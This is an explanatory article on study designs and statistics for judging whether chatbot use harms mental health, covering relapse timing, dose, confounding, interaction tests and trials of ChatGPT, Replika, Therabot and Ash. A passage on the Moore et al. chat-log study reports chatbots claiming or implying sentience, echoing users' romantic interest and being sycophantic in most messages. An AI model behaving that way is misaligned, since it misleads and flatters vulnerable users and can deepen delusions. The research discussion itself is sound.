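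Patients whose use never varies, such as someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night, contribute nothing to the estimate because they have no low-use weeks for comparison. Psychiatrists may worry most about such heavy users. The method is also poor at detecting harm that builds up over many months. It gives a ratio rather than a risk difference, so researchers need data on patients who did not relapse to work out how much the absolute risk rises. If the risk of relapse in an ordinary week is 0.2%, a ratio of 1.71 means an increase of about 0.14 percentage points.

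### When early symptoms fill the high-use weeks

The same ratio of 1.71 could come from a harmless chatbot. Suppose chance alone would put 20 of the 100 relapses in high-use weeks and 80 in ordinary weeks. But 10 of those 80 patients show an early symptom: they stop sleeping a few days before doctors record the relapse. They spend the nights talking to the chatbot, which turns an ordinary week into a high-use week. If these patients use the chatbot less at other times, so that everyone still has 10 high-use weeks, the researchers will again count 30 relapses in high-use weeks and 70 in the rest.

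A lag period can help. With a two-week lag, researchers classify each week by the patient's chatbot use two weeks earlier, before those 10 patients had stopped sleeping. About 20 relapses would then count as following high use, and the ratio would fall to about 1.

But a two-week lag works only if early symptoms last less than two weeks. Some patients become restless or suspicious months before a relapse, so the lag would have to be longer for them. A lag can also hide a real effect. If heavy use caused relapses within days, and high-use weeks were scattered through the year, the two-week lag would also bring the ratio down to about 1. A falling ratio therefore cannot show whether the original association was false or heavy use caused harm quickly. A ratio that stays high with a lag of several months would be better evidence against reverse causation, although a long spell of unemployment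 could still raise both chatbot use and the risk of relapse.

Relapse can also change how much patients use a chatbot afterwards. Suppose patients use a harmless chatbot heavily in one week out of five until they relapse in week 25, and then stop on their psychiatrist's advice. By chance, 20% of relapses will fall in high-use weeks, because a fifth of the weeks before relapse were high-use. But over the year, only 5 of their 50 weeks, or 10%, are high-use, so the chatbot will appear to multiply the rate of relapse by 2.25. Modified versions of the method can allow for this, but researchers have to know that use changed after the relapse.

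### A precedent from cannabis

Psychiatrists have faced these problems in studying cannabis. Patients who keep using it after a first psychotic episode relapse more often than those who stop, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and patients who are becoming unwell may use more of it. Schoeler, Petros and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Continued Cannabis Use and Risk of Relapse in First-Episode Psychosis*, compared periods with and without cannabis use in the same 220 patients. The odds of relapse were 13% higher during periods of use. Cannabis use also predicted later relapse, while relapse did not clearly predict later use. An earlier Australian study by Hides, Dawe and colleagues (2006) found influence in both directions.

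The cannabis researchers also had evidence from experiments in which THC, the main psychoactive ingredient, briefly produced psychotic symptoms in healthy volunteers. Because of those experiments, a modest odds ratio was more convincing evidence of causation for cannabis than it would be for chatbots.

### What dated messages can add

Chat logs could provide the weekly or even hourly record of use that these methods need. They do not depend on memory, and they include what the chatbot said. They can also help researchers account for lost sleep. Messages sent overnight show when a patient was awake, though a patient who sent none may also have been awake.

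*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported, or in some cases whose relatives reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team used a language model to label each message and checked a sample by hand. The model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. Agreement between the model and the human raters was moderate overall (a kappa of 0.57) but close to chance (0.08) on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

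Because the messages are in order, the researchers could examine what happened after particular kinds of messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. The chatbot's affection might have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation might have been more likely to become romantic.

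The 19 logs have no comparison group because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions. They therefore could not check whether chatbots behaved differently with users who stayed well. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, but if GPT-4o flattered everyone that often, the flattery would not explain why these people became deluded and others did not. The team also lacked official diagnoses and mental health outcomes, and many of the logs were incomplete, so someone who had been ill for years could look much like someone who had been well until that month.

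Even a complete log is an unreliable guide to a person's mental state. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, including Østergaard, 2026) points out that two people can write similar things while in very different states. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected chatbot-related episodes, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

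Linked records would supply what Moore and colleagues lacked, but collecting only suspected episodes would bring back a flaw of the hospital record searches. In the earlier example of 100 patients and a harmless chatbot, suppose 20 relapses occur in high-use weeks and 80 in other weeks. If clinicians report all of the first group but only half of the second, because nobody thinks to mention a chatbot in the rest, the researchers will count 20 and 40 and get a rate ratio of 2. A self-controlled study can leave out patients who never relapsed, but relapses in high-use and ordinary weeks must have the same chance of being included.

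UCSF and Stanford University planned to begin a study in 2026 that compares patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. These records could show who was ill before using a chatbot, when each relapse began and whether a change of medication came first. Patients who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and they may leave out chats that they deleted or had on another app. But with both the logs and the records, researchers could compare different weeks for the same patient and account for some of the other changes between them.

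Sarma hopes the study will find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents. A marker can be useful for an alert without being a cause. If late-night messages only signal a relapse, as frequent showers signal his patient's mania, an alert could still reach a doctor in time, but cutting off the chatbot would not treat the illness.

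## The MIT and OpenAI trial and the problem of dose

Random assignment can show how people would have felt if they had used a chatbot differently, at least for the aspects of use that researchers assign. Even complete chat logs cannot show this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for four weeks.

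Participants agreed to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a topic. Some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could discuss anything. This made nine combinations of format and topic, with about 109 people in each.

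The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of these is a symptom scale for a mental illness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper from OpenAI, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report that participants were less lonely on average at the end but also socialised less. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because people may join a study when they are lonelier than usual and then drift back to normal. A comparison group can change the conclusion. In a study of new college students described by 404 Media, only texting with another person had a significant effect, even though that person was a stranger.

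### Participants chose their own dose

Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28. Those who used ChatGPT longer ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10). These coefficients are for one standard deviation of daily use, so someone that far above the average would end up only 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than an average user who started out equally lonely.

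The researchers randomly assigned the format and topic, but participants chose how long to talk. The dose result is therefore observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. It is better evidence than the survey results on daily AI use and depression, because the researchers had usage logs and knew how lonely people were at baseline. But, as in the Character.AI study, people who became lonelier during the trial may have used the chatbot more as a result. Five minutes a day was enough to earn the $100, so those who talked for 20 probably had some other reason to continue.

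The loneliness result is also fragile. When the researchers added participants' personal traits to the model, the coefficient for minutes fell to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. One of their regressions has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, about five for each participant. This suggests the researchers treated several rows of data from one person as if each came from a different person, which would make the p-values too small.

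A revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned format or topic. It still reports consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

In the first version of the paper, participants with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached were lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. The revised version also links dependence and problematic use to finding the chatbot socially attractive. Trust might lead people to depend on a chatbot, but relying on it every day for a month might also build trust.

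### The 1,558 people left out

The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the results leave out 1,558 of them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that, among other exclusions, the researchers removed 644 people for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and 101 for using the chatbot too little.

Many of these exclusions depended on what people did during the trial, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, the researchers excluded 29 people who had been given a voice format but typed instead. Nobody in the text groups could break the equivalent rule, because their accounts had no access to the more advanced voice mode.

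Some evidence suggests that the remaining groups did not match. In the first survey, 31.6% of those assigned personal topics said they would choose a chatbot for talking about personal issues, compared with 24.9% of those assigned open-ended conversations and 20.2% of those assigned non-personal topics. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce differences this large in only about one trial in 300. This may be because people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot dropped out when they had to do it every day.

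The exclusions also affect the dose result. They remove the lowest doses by leaving out people who hardly used the chatbot, and they also leave out anyone who used it heavily, felt worse and quit.

### Why adjusting for minutes can mislead

In the first version of the analysis, the researchers compared formats after adjusting for how long people talked. Phang and colleagues report that, with this adjustment, both voice formats were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. The adjustment does not necessarily make the comparison fairer, because the format itself changed how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while the two voice groups averaged 5.56 and 6.16.

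The invented figures below show what can go wrong. Each format has 100 lonely people and 100 others, and neither format affects anyone's loneliness.

| Format | Daily use by lonely people | Daily use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Voice | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

The text and voice groups are equally lonely overall. But if researchers compare only people who talked for 10 minutes a day, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are. This comparison makes voice seem to prevent loneliness, even though it only makes people talk longer.

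Real data overlap more than this, so the error is smaller, but in an ordinary linear regression it follows an exact rule:

adjusted effect of voice = overall effect of voice − (coefficient for minutes × extra minutes due to voice)

If voice has no overall effect on loneliness but adds 1.5 minutes of use a day, and each minute goes with 0.02 points more loneliness, the effect adjusted for time will be −0.03, and voice will look slightly beneficial, as it did in the first version. Voice may reduce loneliness while longer use cancels out the benefit, but the same result would appear if voice had no effect and lonely people talked for longer.

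Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing everyone according to the format they were assigned, and adjusting only for what they measured before assignment.

### Could the format stand in for minutes?

Since voice made people talk longer, a researcher might try to use the random assignment as an instrument to study the effect of time. An instrument is something that changes the exposure and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The voice groups talked for an average of about 1.5 minutes a day longer than the text groups. If they had also ended the month 0.03 points lonelier, each extra daily minute would seem to have added 0.02 points (0.03 ÷ 1.5).

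This removes the problem of lonely people choosing to talk more, because random assignment puts similar numbers of them in each format. But it works only if voice affects loneliness solely through extra minutes. That is hard to believe because a warm voice might comfort people more than text does, however long they listen. Suppose voice itself lowers loneliness by 0.03 points and the extra time raises it by 0.03. The groups would end up equally lonely, and the calculation would wrongly show that extra minutes are harmless. Fang and colleagues included different voices to test for such effects, so they could hardly assume there were none.

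The minutes are also uncertain, because the researchers had to estimate how long text users spent on each conversation. If the true average was one minute higher, the gap between voice and text would be 0.5 minutes instead of 1.5, and the estimated harm per minute would triple.

A random daily time limit would be a better instrument because it would change the amount of use without changing the chatbot's voice or personality. However, being cut off mid-conversation could upset someone directly. The estimate would also apply only to people whose use the limit changed. A one-hour limit would exclude, for example, people who always stop after ten minutes or who switch to Gemini when the hour is up.

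### Lonely people stayed lonely

The coefficient for initial loneliness was 0.88, much larger than the 0.03 for minutes. Someone who started the month one point lonelier than another participant tended to finish it 0.88 points lonelier. Loneliness changes slowly, so one would expect a similar figure if everyone had spent the month without a chatbot.

Effect modification would mean that extra minutes did more harm to people who were lonely to begin with. To test for it, researchers need to add an interaction term, which multiplies the two variables:

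final loneliness = a + b × minutes + c × initial loneliness + d × (minutes × initial loneliness)

Here c is the 0.88, and d measures effect modification. Suppose b is 0.03, d is 0.05, and both variables are measured from their averages. One standard deviation of extra use is then associated with 0.03 points more loneliness in a person of average initial loneliness, and 0.08 points more in someone who started a point lonelier. If d is zero, the increase is 0.03 points for both, however large c is.

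Fang and colleagues tested whether initial loneliness changed the effect of format or topic and found no significant interaction. They do not report whether loneliness interacted with minutes of use. Because participants chose their own minutes, such an interaction could reflect different reasons for heavy use instead of different sensitivity to it. Detecting an interaction also takes many more participants than detecting an average effect.

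Phang and colleagues do report one such result. Among people with high initial emotional dependence, those assigned the engaging voice improved more than those assigned text. But the researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, when participants had already used their assigned format for several days. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so early enthusiasm could have raised the voice users' first scores and then worn off.

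### People who choose voice

Phang and colleagues also used software to look for signs of emotional content, such as affection or requests for support, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to text or voice at random, the chatbot's own messages showed these signs more often in text than in either voice mode. This suggests that much of the difference in ordinary use comes from who chooses voice and what they want to talk about.

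The researchers then followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most rarely had emotional conversations, but a small number showed signs of emotion in more than half of theirs. Over three months, most changed little, while a few became more emotional in their conversations and others less. OpenAI did not know what else was happening in their lives, so it could not tell whether the chatbot caused these changes.

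In the trial, too, the heaviest users, those in the top tenths for total time, had significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic, so a chatbot's design may influence who becomes a heavy user.

### What a study of dose needs

The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day. The hypothetical patient with bipolar disorder who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night uses it more than eight times as much, so no analysis of the trial can show what that amount of use does.

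Researchers could not ethically ask patients to talk to a chatbot for four hours a night, but they could recruit people who already do and randomly assign some of them to use it less. One group might keep its usual habits, another might be limited to two hours, and a third to 30 minutes. The researchers should compare the groups by their assigned limits, even if some people exceed them, because those who do probably differ from those who comply. They would also need to record use of other chatbots. The MIT trial's logs covered only the special accounts, although about a third of participants had been using other assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more than a few times a week.

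Chatbots may do no harm below some threshold of use. Suppose the monthly risk of deterioration is 10% for anyone who uses a chatbot for up to two hours a day, and 16% for anyone who uses it more. In a trial like MIT's, everyone would be below the threshold, and researchers would find no effect of dose. If they instead compared equal groups using a chatbot for half an hour, an hour and a half, three hours and five hours a day, a straight line fitted to the results would rise by about 1.6 percentage points per hour. They might then wrongly conclude that cutting down from an hour and a half to half an hour helps. To find the threshold, they would have to compare neighbouring groups, and they would need about 490 people in each to detect a difference between 10% and 16%. The tenth of participants who used the chatbot most in the MIT trial numbered only 98.

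Average daily minutes also may not show how chatbot use is spread over time. Someone who averages 28 minutes a day for four weeks uses it for about 13 hours in total, which could mean 28 minutes every evening or six and a half hours on each of two sleepless nights. For a patient prone to mania, the two sleepless nights are likely to be more dangerous.

Trials should measure the dose separately for each purpose of conversation. Software used by Shi and colleagues classified 43.1% of conversations as emotional support among MIT participants assigned personal topics, but only 9.6% among those free to talk about anything. Two people who spend the same number of minutes with a chatbot could therefore have very different amounts of emotional conversation. A trial could limit emotional conversations and leave practical ones alone, or do the reverse. It should also record signs of compulsive use.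 When Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use was among the factors that helped to explain it.

### When use and symptoms drive each other

Researchers cannot control patients' chatbot use for years, so they will also need to study patients who choose their own dose. This is especially difficult if heavy use worsens symptoms and worse symptoms then increase use, because the ordinary ways of adjusting for symptoms fail, as another invented example shows.

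In January, 800 of 1,600 patients happen to use a chatbot heavily and the other 800 lightly, with no difference in health between them. Heavy use disturbs sleep, so 50% of the heavy users develop insomnia, compared with 25% of the light users. In February, 75% of the patients with insomnia use the chatbot heavily, compared with 25% of the others. In March, 40% of those with insomnia and 10% of the others relapse, regardless of how much they used the chatbot in February.

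If all the patients had used it heavily in both months, half would have developed insomnia and 25% would have relapsed. If all had used it lightly, 17.5% would have relapsed. The true effect is the difference of 7.5 percentage points, but researchers could arrive at three different answers:

| Analysis | Relapse with heavy use in both months | Relapse with light use in both months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
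| No adjustment | 32.5% | 13% | 19.5 points |
| Comparing patients with the same sleep | 40% with insomnia, 10% without | 40% with insomnia, 10% without | 0 points |
| Weighting | 25% | 17.5% | 7.5 points |

Without adjusting for sleep, the estimate of harm is too high because patients with insomnia are more likely to keep using the chatbot heavily. Comparing only patients who sleep equally well removes that bias, but it also leaves the harm out of the estimate, because the chatbot causes relapses through insomnia.

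The weighting comes from marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed in the 1990s. Researchers estimate how likely each patient was to use the chatbot as they did, given their earlier use and symptoms, and give more weight to patients whose use was unexpected. Among those who used it heavily in both months, 300 have insomnia and 100 do not. The patients with insomnia had a 75% chance of heavy use in February, so each counts as 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33 people. The others had a 25% chance, so each counts as four. Both groups now count as 400 people, which restores the even split that heavy use in January produced. Of these 800 weighted people, 200 relapse (160 with insomnia and 40 without), which gives the correct rate of 25%. The same procedure gives 17.5% for the light users.

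With more months of data, researchers multiply each patient's probabilities together, so a patient with an unusual history can count as hundreds of people and make the result unstable. The method also fails if everyone with a certain symptom behaves the same way. If every patient who is becoming manic uses the chatbot heavily, for example, there are no light users to compare them with. Like any other adjustment, weighting can correct only for what researchers measured.

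### Giving a chatbot to people who did not ask for one

Assigning the dose solves the problem of choice, but it puts some people in conversations they would not have chosen. Shi and colleagues studied this in two experiments separate from the MIT trial. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers assigned them a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, mostly at random and regardless of their preference, and analysed the ratings of 944 people.

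About two-thirds of participants had wanted the AI. Of these, those who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied with the conversation, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a human, and they felt more empathy from their partner. Participants who had wanted a human did not rate the AI significantly higher than a human for empathy or enjoyment, though they were about half a point more satisfied with it. The paper's title is therefore slightly too strong. Software scored the AI as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted it, so the difference seems to lie in how people received its replies.

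If choice also matters for mental health, a trial that gives everyone a chatbot could underestimate its effect on people who would have sought one out, because the average would include the other participants. Researchers can avoid this by asking about preferences before randomising and reporting the effect separately for each preference, as Shi and colleagues did. Their results are only a modest guide to what such a trial would find, because they are based on ratings given straight after a short chat, and the alternative to the chatbot was a stranger instead of a friend or therapist.

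Assigning people to use a chatbot can also change whether they want to talk to one about personal issues. Over the four weeks of the MIT trial, the share of participants who would choose a chatbot for this rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). The share choosing a chatbot rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and 9.5 points among those free to talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics. Because the topics were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of an effect than the result for minutes of use, although it is weakened by the groups' different starting levels.

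A lonely patient could come out of a few weeks of assigned conversations with a habit of confiding in a chatbot instead of in other people. Researchers who run such trials should warn participants about this and check on them for some time after the assigned use ends.

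## Experiments with vulnerable users, patients and simulated patients

The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all does harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika for at least ten minutes a day or playing word games such as Wordle every day. The study also checked whether psychologically vulnerable people reacted differently.

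### Replika or word games

Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played the games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

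Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Most people told to use a companion chatbot evidently don't become attached to it, though people who seek one out may react differently.

Guingrich and Graziano measured participants' current mental health conditions, loneliness, neuroticism, self-esteem and social health on the first day. An algorithm that groups people with similar scores then divided the chatbot users into 31 "vulnerable" people and 47 others. The vulnerable users did not report a significantly greater impact on their social lives than the others (p = 0.40).

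Participants rated how harmful or helpful Replika had been for their relationships and social interactions, but the outcome was how far each rating was from neutral. Someone who found Replika very harmful therefore got the same score as someone who found it very helpful. The ratings also relied on participants to judge cause and effect, and they did not measure symptoms.

Even with a better outcome measure, comparing vulnerable chatbot users with other chatbot users would not test for effect modification. The invented figures below show the change in loneliness over three weeks, and negative numbers mean improvement.

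| Group | Change with chatbot | Change with word games | Effect of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vulnerable people who played word games became less lonely, perhaps because they had joined the study at a bad time. Those who used the chatbot did not improve in this way. This harm is visible only when they are compared with the word-game players, because within the chatbot group vulnerable people did as well as others.

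Guingrich and Graziano repeated their comparison among the word-game players and found no significant difference there either. But two separate nonsignificant results do not show that the effects are the same. To show that, they would need an interaction test, which compares the two effects directly, and they do not report one.

### How many people an interaction test needs

The comparison of 31 and 47 people could also have missed a large difference. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two group averages is:

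standard error = √(1/31 + 1/47) = 0.23

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.65 standard deviations. In the meta-analysis that the Facebook researchers cited, psychological interventions improved emotional state by less than half that amount, 0.27 standard deviations. If the word-game group contained a similar mix of vulnerable people and others, an interaction test would have a standard error of 0.33 and could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.92.

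Interaction tests are less precise because they compare two estimates, each based on only part of the sample. Suppose a trial assigns half of its N participants to a chatbot. The standard error of the average effect is 2/√N. If half of the participants are ill, the separate effects among ill people and among the others each have a standard error of 2/√(N/2). The difference between those effects combines both errors, so its standard error is 4/√N, twice that of the average effect.

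Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. An interaction therefore needs about four times the sample of an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times if it is half as large. For example, a trial would need about 780 people to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about 3,100 to detect a difference of 0.2 between the effects on ill and healthy people, and about 12,500 to detect a difference of 0.1.

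These figures assume that half of the participants are ill. If only one in ten is, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes eleven times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, instead of four times. A trial in the general population is therefore a very inefficient way to study patients, unless the researchers deliberately recruit many of them.

### When to believe a subgroup result

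Trials can also find differences that do not exist. If researchers test ten unrelated subgroup differences and none is real, they still have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Methodologists therefore consider several things before believing that an effect differs between groups:

- whether the researchers predicted the difference, and its direction, before seeing the data
- whether they defined the groups using information from before random assignment
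- whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation
- how many other subgroups they tested
- whether they chose any cut-off score in advance
- whether other trials or a plausible mechanism support the finding

Guingrich and Graziano's study meets some of these criteria. They registered their prediction in advance and measured vulnerability before participants knew which task they would get. But they used an algorithm to separate vulnerable people from others based on the participants' own scores, so the dividing line might differ in another sample.

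In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to use Flourish, an app with an AI wellbeing coach, for six weeks or to wait for it. The app improved positive emotions and reduced loneliness slightly, but it did not significantly change depression or anxiety. Its effects did not vary significantly with students' baseline mental health after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

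This does not show that the effects were equal. With one measurement per person, a trial of 486 people can reliably detect a difference of only about half a standard deviation between two equal halves. The app's effect on positive emotions at week six was smaller than that, at 0.33. (Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.)

### Therabot's patients

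A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot based on established methods of psychotherapy, and tested it on people with clinical symptoms. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial had no group for psychosis or bipolar disorder.

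The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group had four weeks of unlimited access with regular prompts, then four weeks in which they could start conversations themselves. They used it for about six hours on average. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by 51% in people with depression and 31% in people with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in people at risk of an eating disorder.

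These percentages describe changes within the Therabot group, so they overstate its effect if people on the waiting list improved too. If depression had fallen by 20% on the waiting list, for example, Therabot would account for 31 of the 51 percentage points. Therabot did reduce all three kinds of symptom more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Because the trial assigned access at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot can help some people who are already ill. Some of the benefit may have come from expecting to improve, since people on a waiting list know they are not being treated.

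Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, says the results are comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial did not assign anyone to a therapist, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients.

Participants also used Therabot more at times associated with being unwell, such as the middle of the night. The randomised comparison suggests that the chatbot was probably helping, so this looks like reverse causation, in which being unwell led people to use it more. A researcher who had only the chat logs might have suspected that the chatbot was making people worse.

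The trial provides less evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 106 Therabot users had suffered a particular harm, the true risk could have been almost 3%. (When an event does not occur among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ n.) Close supervision may also have prevented harm that would otherwise have occurred. Staff were ready to step in if a participant became suicidal or Therabot replied inappropriately, and Michael Heinz, the first author, says they "did not see this often".

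### Joining a study on a bad week

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, another chatbot designed for mental health. After ten weeks, depression and anxiety had fallen substantially, by 0.93 and 0.79 standard deviations respectively, but the study had no control group. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

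To join the study, people had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire or on a similar one for anxiety. This makes some improvement likely even if Ash does nothing. Consider a woman whose depression score is usually 9 but varies from 5 to 13. She can join in a week when she scores 12, but not in a week when she scores 7. At the next survey, she will probably be closer to 9, and the researchers will record an improvement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It occurs whenever researchers select people for an extreme score on a measure that varies, and a simple formula gives its expected size:

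expected fall = (1 − r) × (average score at entry − average score of the population they came from)

Here r is the correlation between two scores for the same untreated person. People entered the Ash study with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.5. If everyone who responded to the advertisements averaged 10 and r were 0.6, scores would fall by 2.2 points without any treatment. The actual fall was about 4.6 points, assuming the researchers standardised it by the spread of baseline scores, so regression to the mean would explain almost half of it.

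Some participants would also have recovered for other reasons, since episodes of depression often end without treatment. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery and placebo effects may have contributed to the improvement, but argue that it was larger than the 16% typically seen in the control groups of therapy trials. However, people in those control groups may have joined in different circumstances. The Therabot trial avoided this problem by comparing chatbot users with a waiting-list group selected in the same way.

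Regression to the mean can also hide harm. If patients would have improved by four points on their own but improve by only two because of a chatbot, the chatbot has harmed them but will look beneficial. It is only slightly reassuring that 5 of 217 Ash users had worse depression at six weeks, because people who join a study during a bad spell are less likely to get worse afterwards. That count also leaves out 82 of the 299 participants. If ten of them had deteriorated, the rate would be 5% instead of 2.3%.

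A second study of Ash looked for a harm closer to AI psychosis. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, including Karthik Sarma, 2026) asked users whether they had "special abilities that others do not". The average answer among 1,284 people hardly changed over four weeks, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale. But if 1% of users had become grandiose enough to raise their answers by two points, the average would have risen by only 0.02, too little to notice. The study also included only people who completed both surveys, which someone becoming manic might not do.

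### From therapy chatbots to ChatGPT

Therabot's results do not show that ChatGPT is safe for someone with psychosis or mania, because the products, the illnesses and the ways people use the chatbots differ. Therabot's developers tested its replies for years before the trial, and staff checked its conversations. Heinz and colleagues write that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". Dartmouth quotes Heinz as saying that no generative AI is ready to work in mental health without supervision.

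The same kind of reply can also help with one illness and worsen another. Hull and colleagues found empathic validation in 97.1% of the conversation segments they analysed. Telling a depressed man that his sadness makes sense is ordinary therapy, but telling a man with paranoia that his fear of the neighbours makes sense may strengthen a delusion. Ash's researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders or active suicidal thoughts, so their results cannot show whether Ash can tell these situations apart.

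The amount of use also matters, and Therabot's users averaged six hours over the whole trial, while the hypothetical patient with bipolar disorder spends that long with a chatbot in a night and a half. A fair test of ChatGPT in mania would need patients with bipolar disorder, the product they use and realistic amounts of use. Conversely, evidence that ChatGPT harmed such patients would not show that Therabot harms people with anxiety.

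### Trials of general chatbots

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 147 adults to nine conversations with ChatGPT over three weeks, nine sessions with a therapy app, or no intervention. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 0.44 standard deviations more in the ChatGPT group than in the no-intervention group. But this comparison was exploratory, and on a second depression scale the difference was only 0.12 and not significant. The therapy app did no better than ChatGPT on any measure.

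The researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes many of the people whose safety is most in doubt. No participant reported an adverse event, but one would expect that in a small trial without such patients, even if ChatGPT is dangerous for some of those patients.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run much larger trials. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. When asked later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The group that discussed problems had slightly lower wellbeing than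 the control group straight after the conversation, but the two groups were no different two to three weeks later.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse, because an average can hide them. They used two-question screening tests for depression and for anxiety, each scored from 0 to 6, with 3 as the clinical threshold. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold or worsened by at least two points. The similar rates are evidence against a large difference in harm between the topics. But everyone talked to GPT-4o, so the rates would also have been similar if all the conversations had been equally harmful.

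These measures are particularly poor at detecting deterioration in users who are already ill. The researchers' four categories would record someone who starts above the threshold and gets worse as having "stayed unwell". The two-point rule can detect a rise from 4 to 6, but the scale ends at 6, so neither measure could detect deterioration in the most severely ill participants, who started at 5 or 6.

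The size of the control group also limited the trial. If the nine groups were equal in size, about 256 people were in the control group, which talked about hobbies. Comparing them with everyone else could reliably detect a rise in the deterioration rate from 7% to about 12%, but not a smaller one. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. They caution that generalising from one short conversation to vulnerable people who use chatbots for long periods is very difficult.

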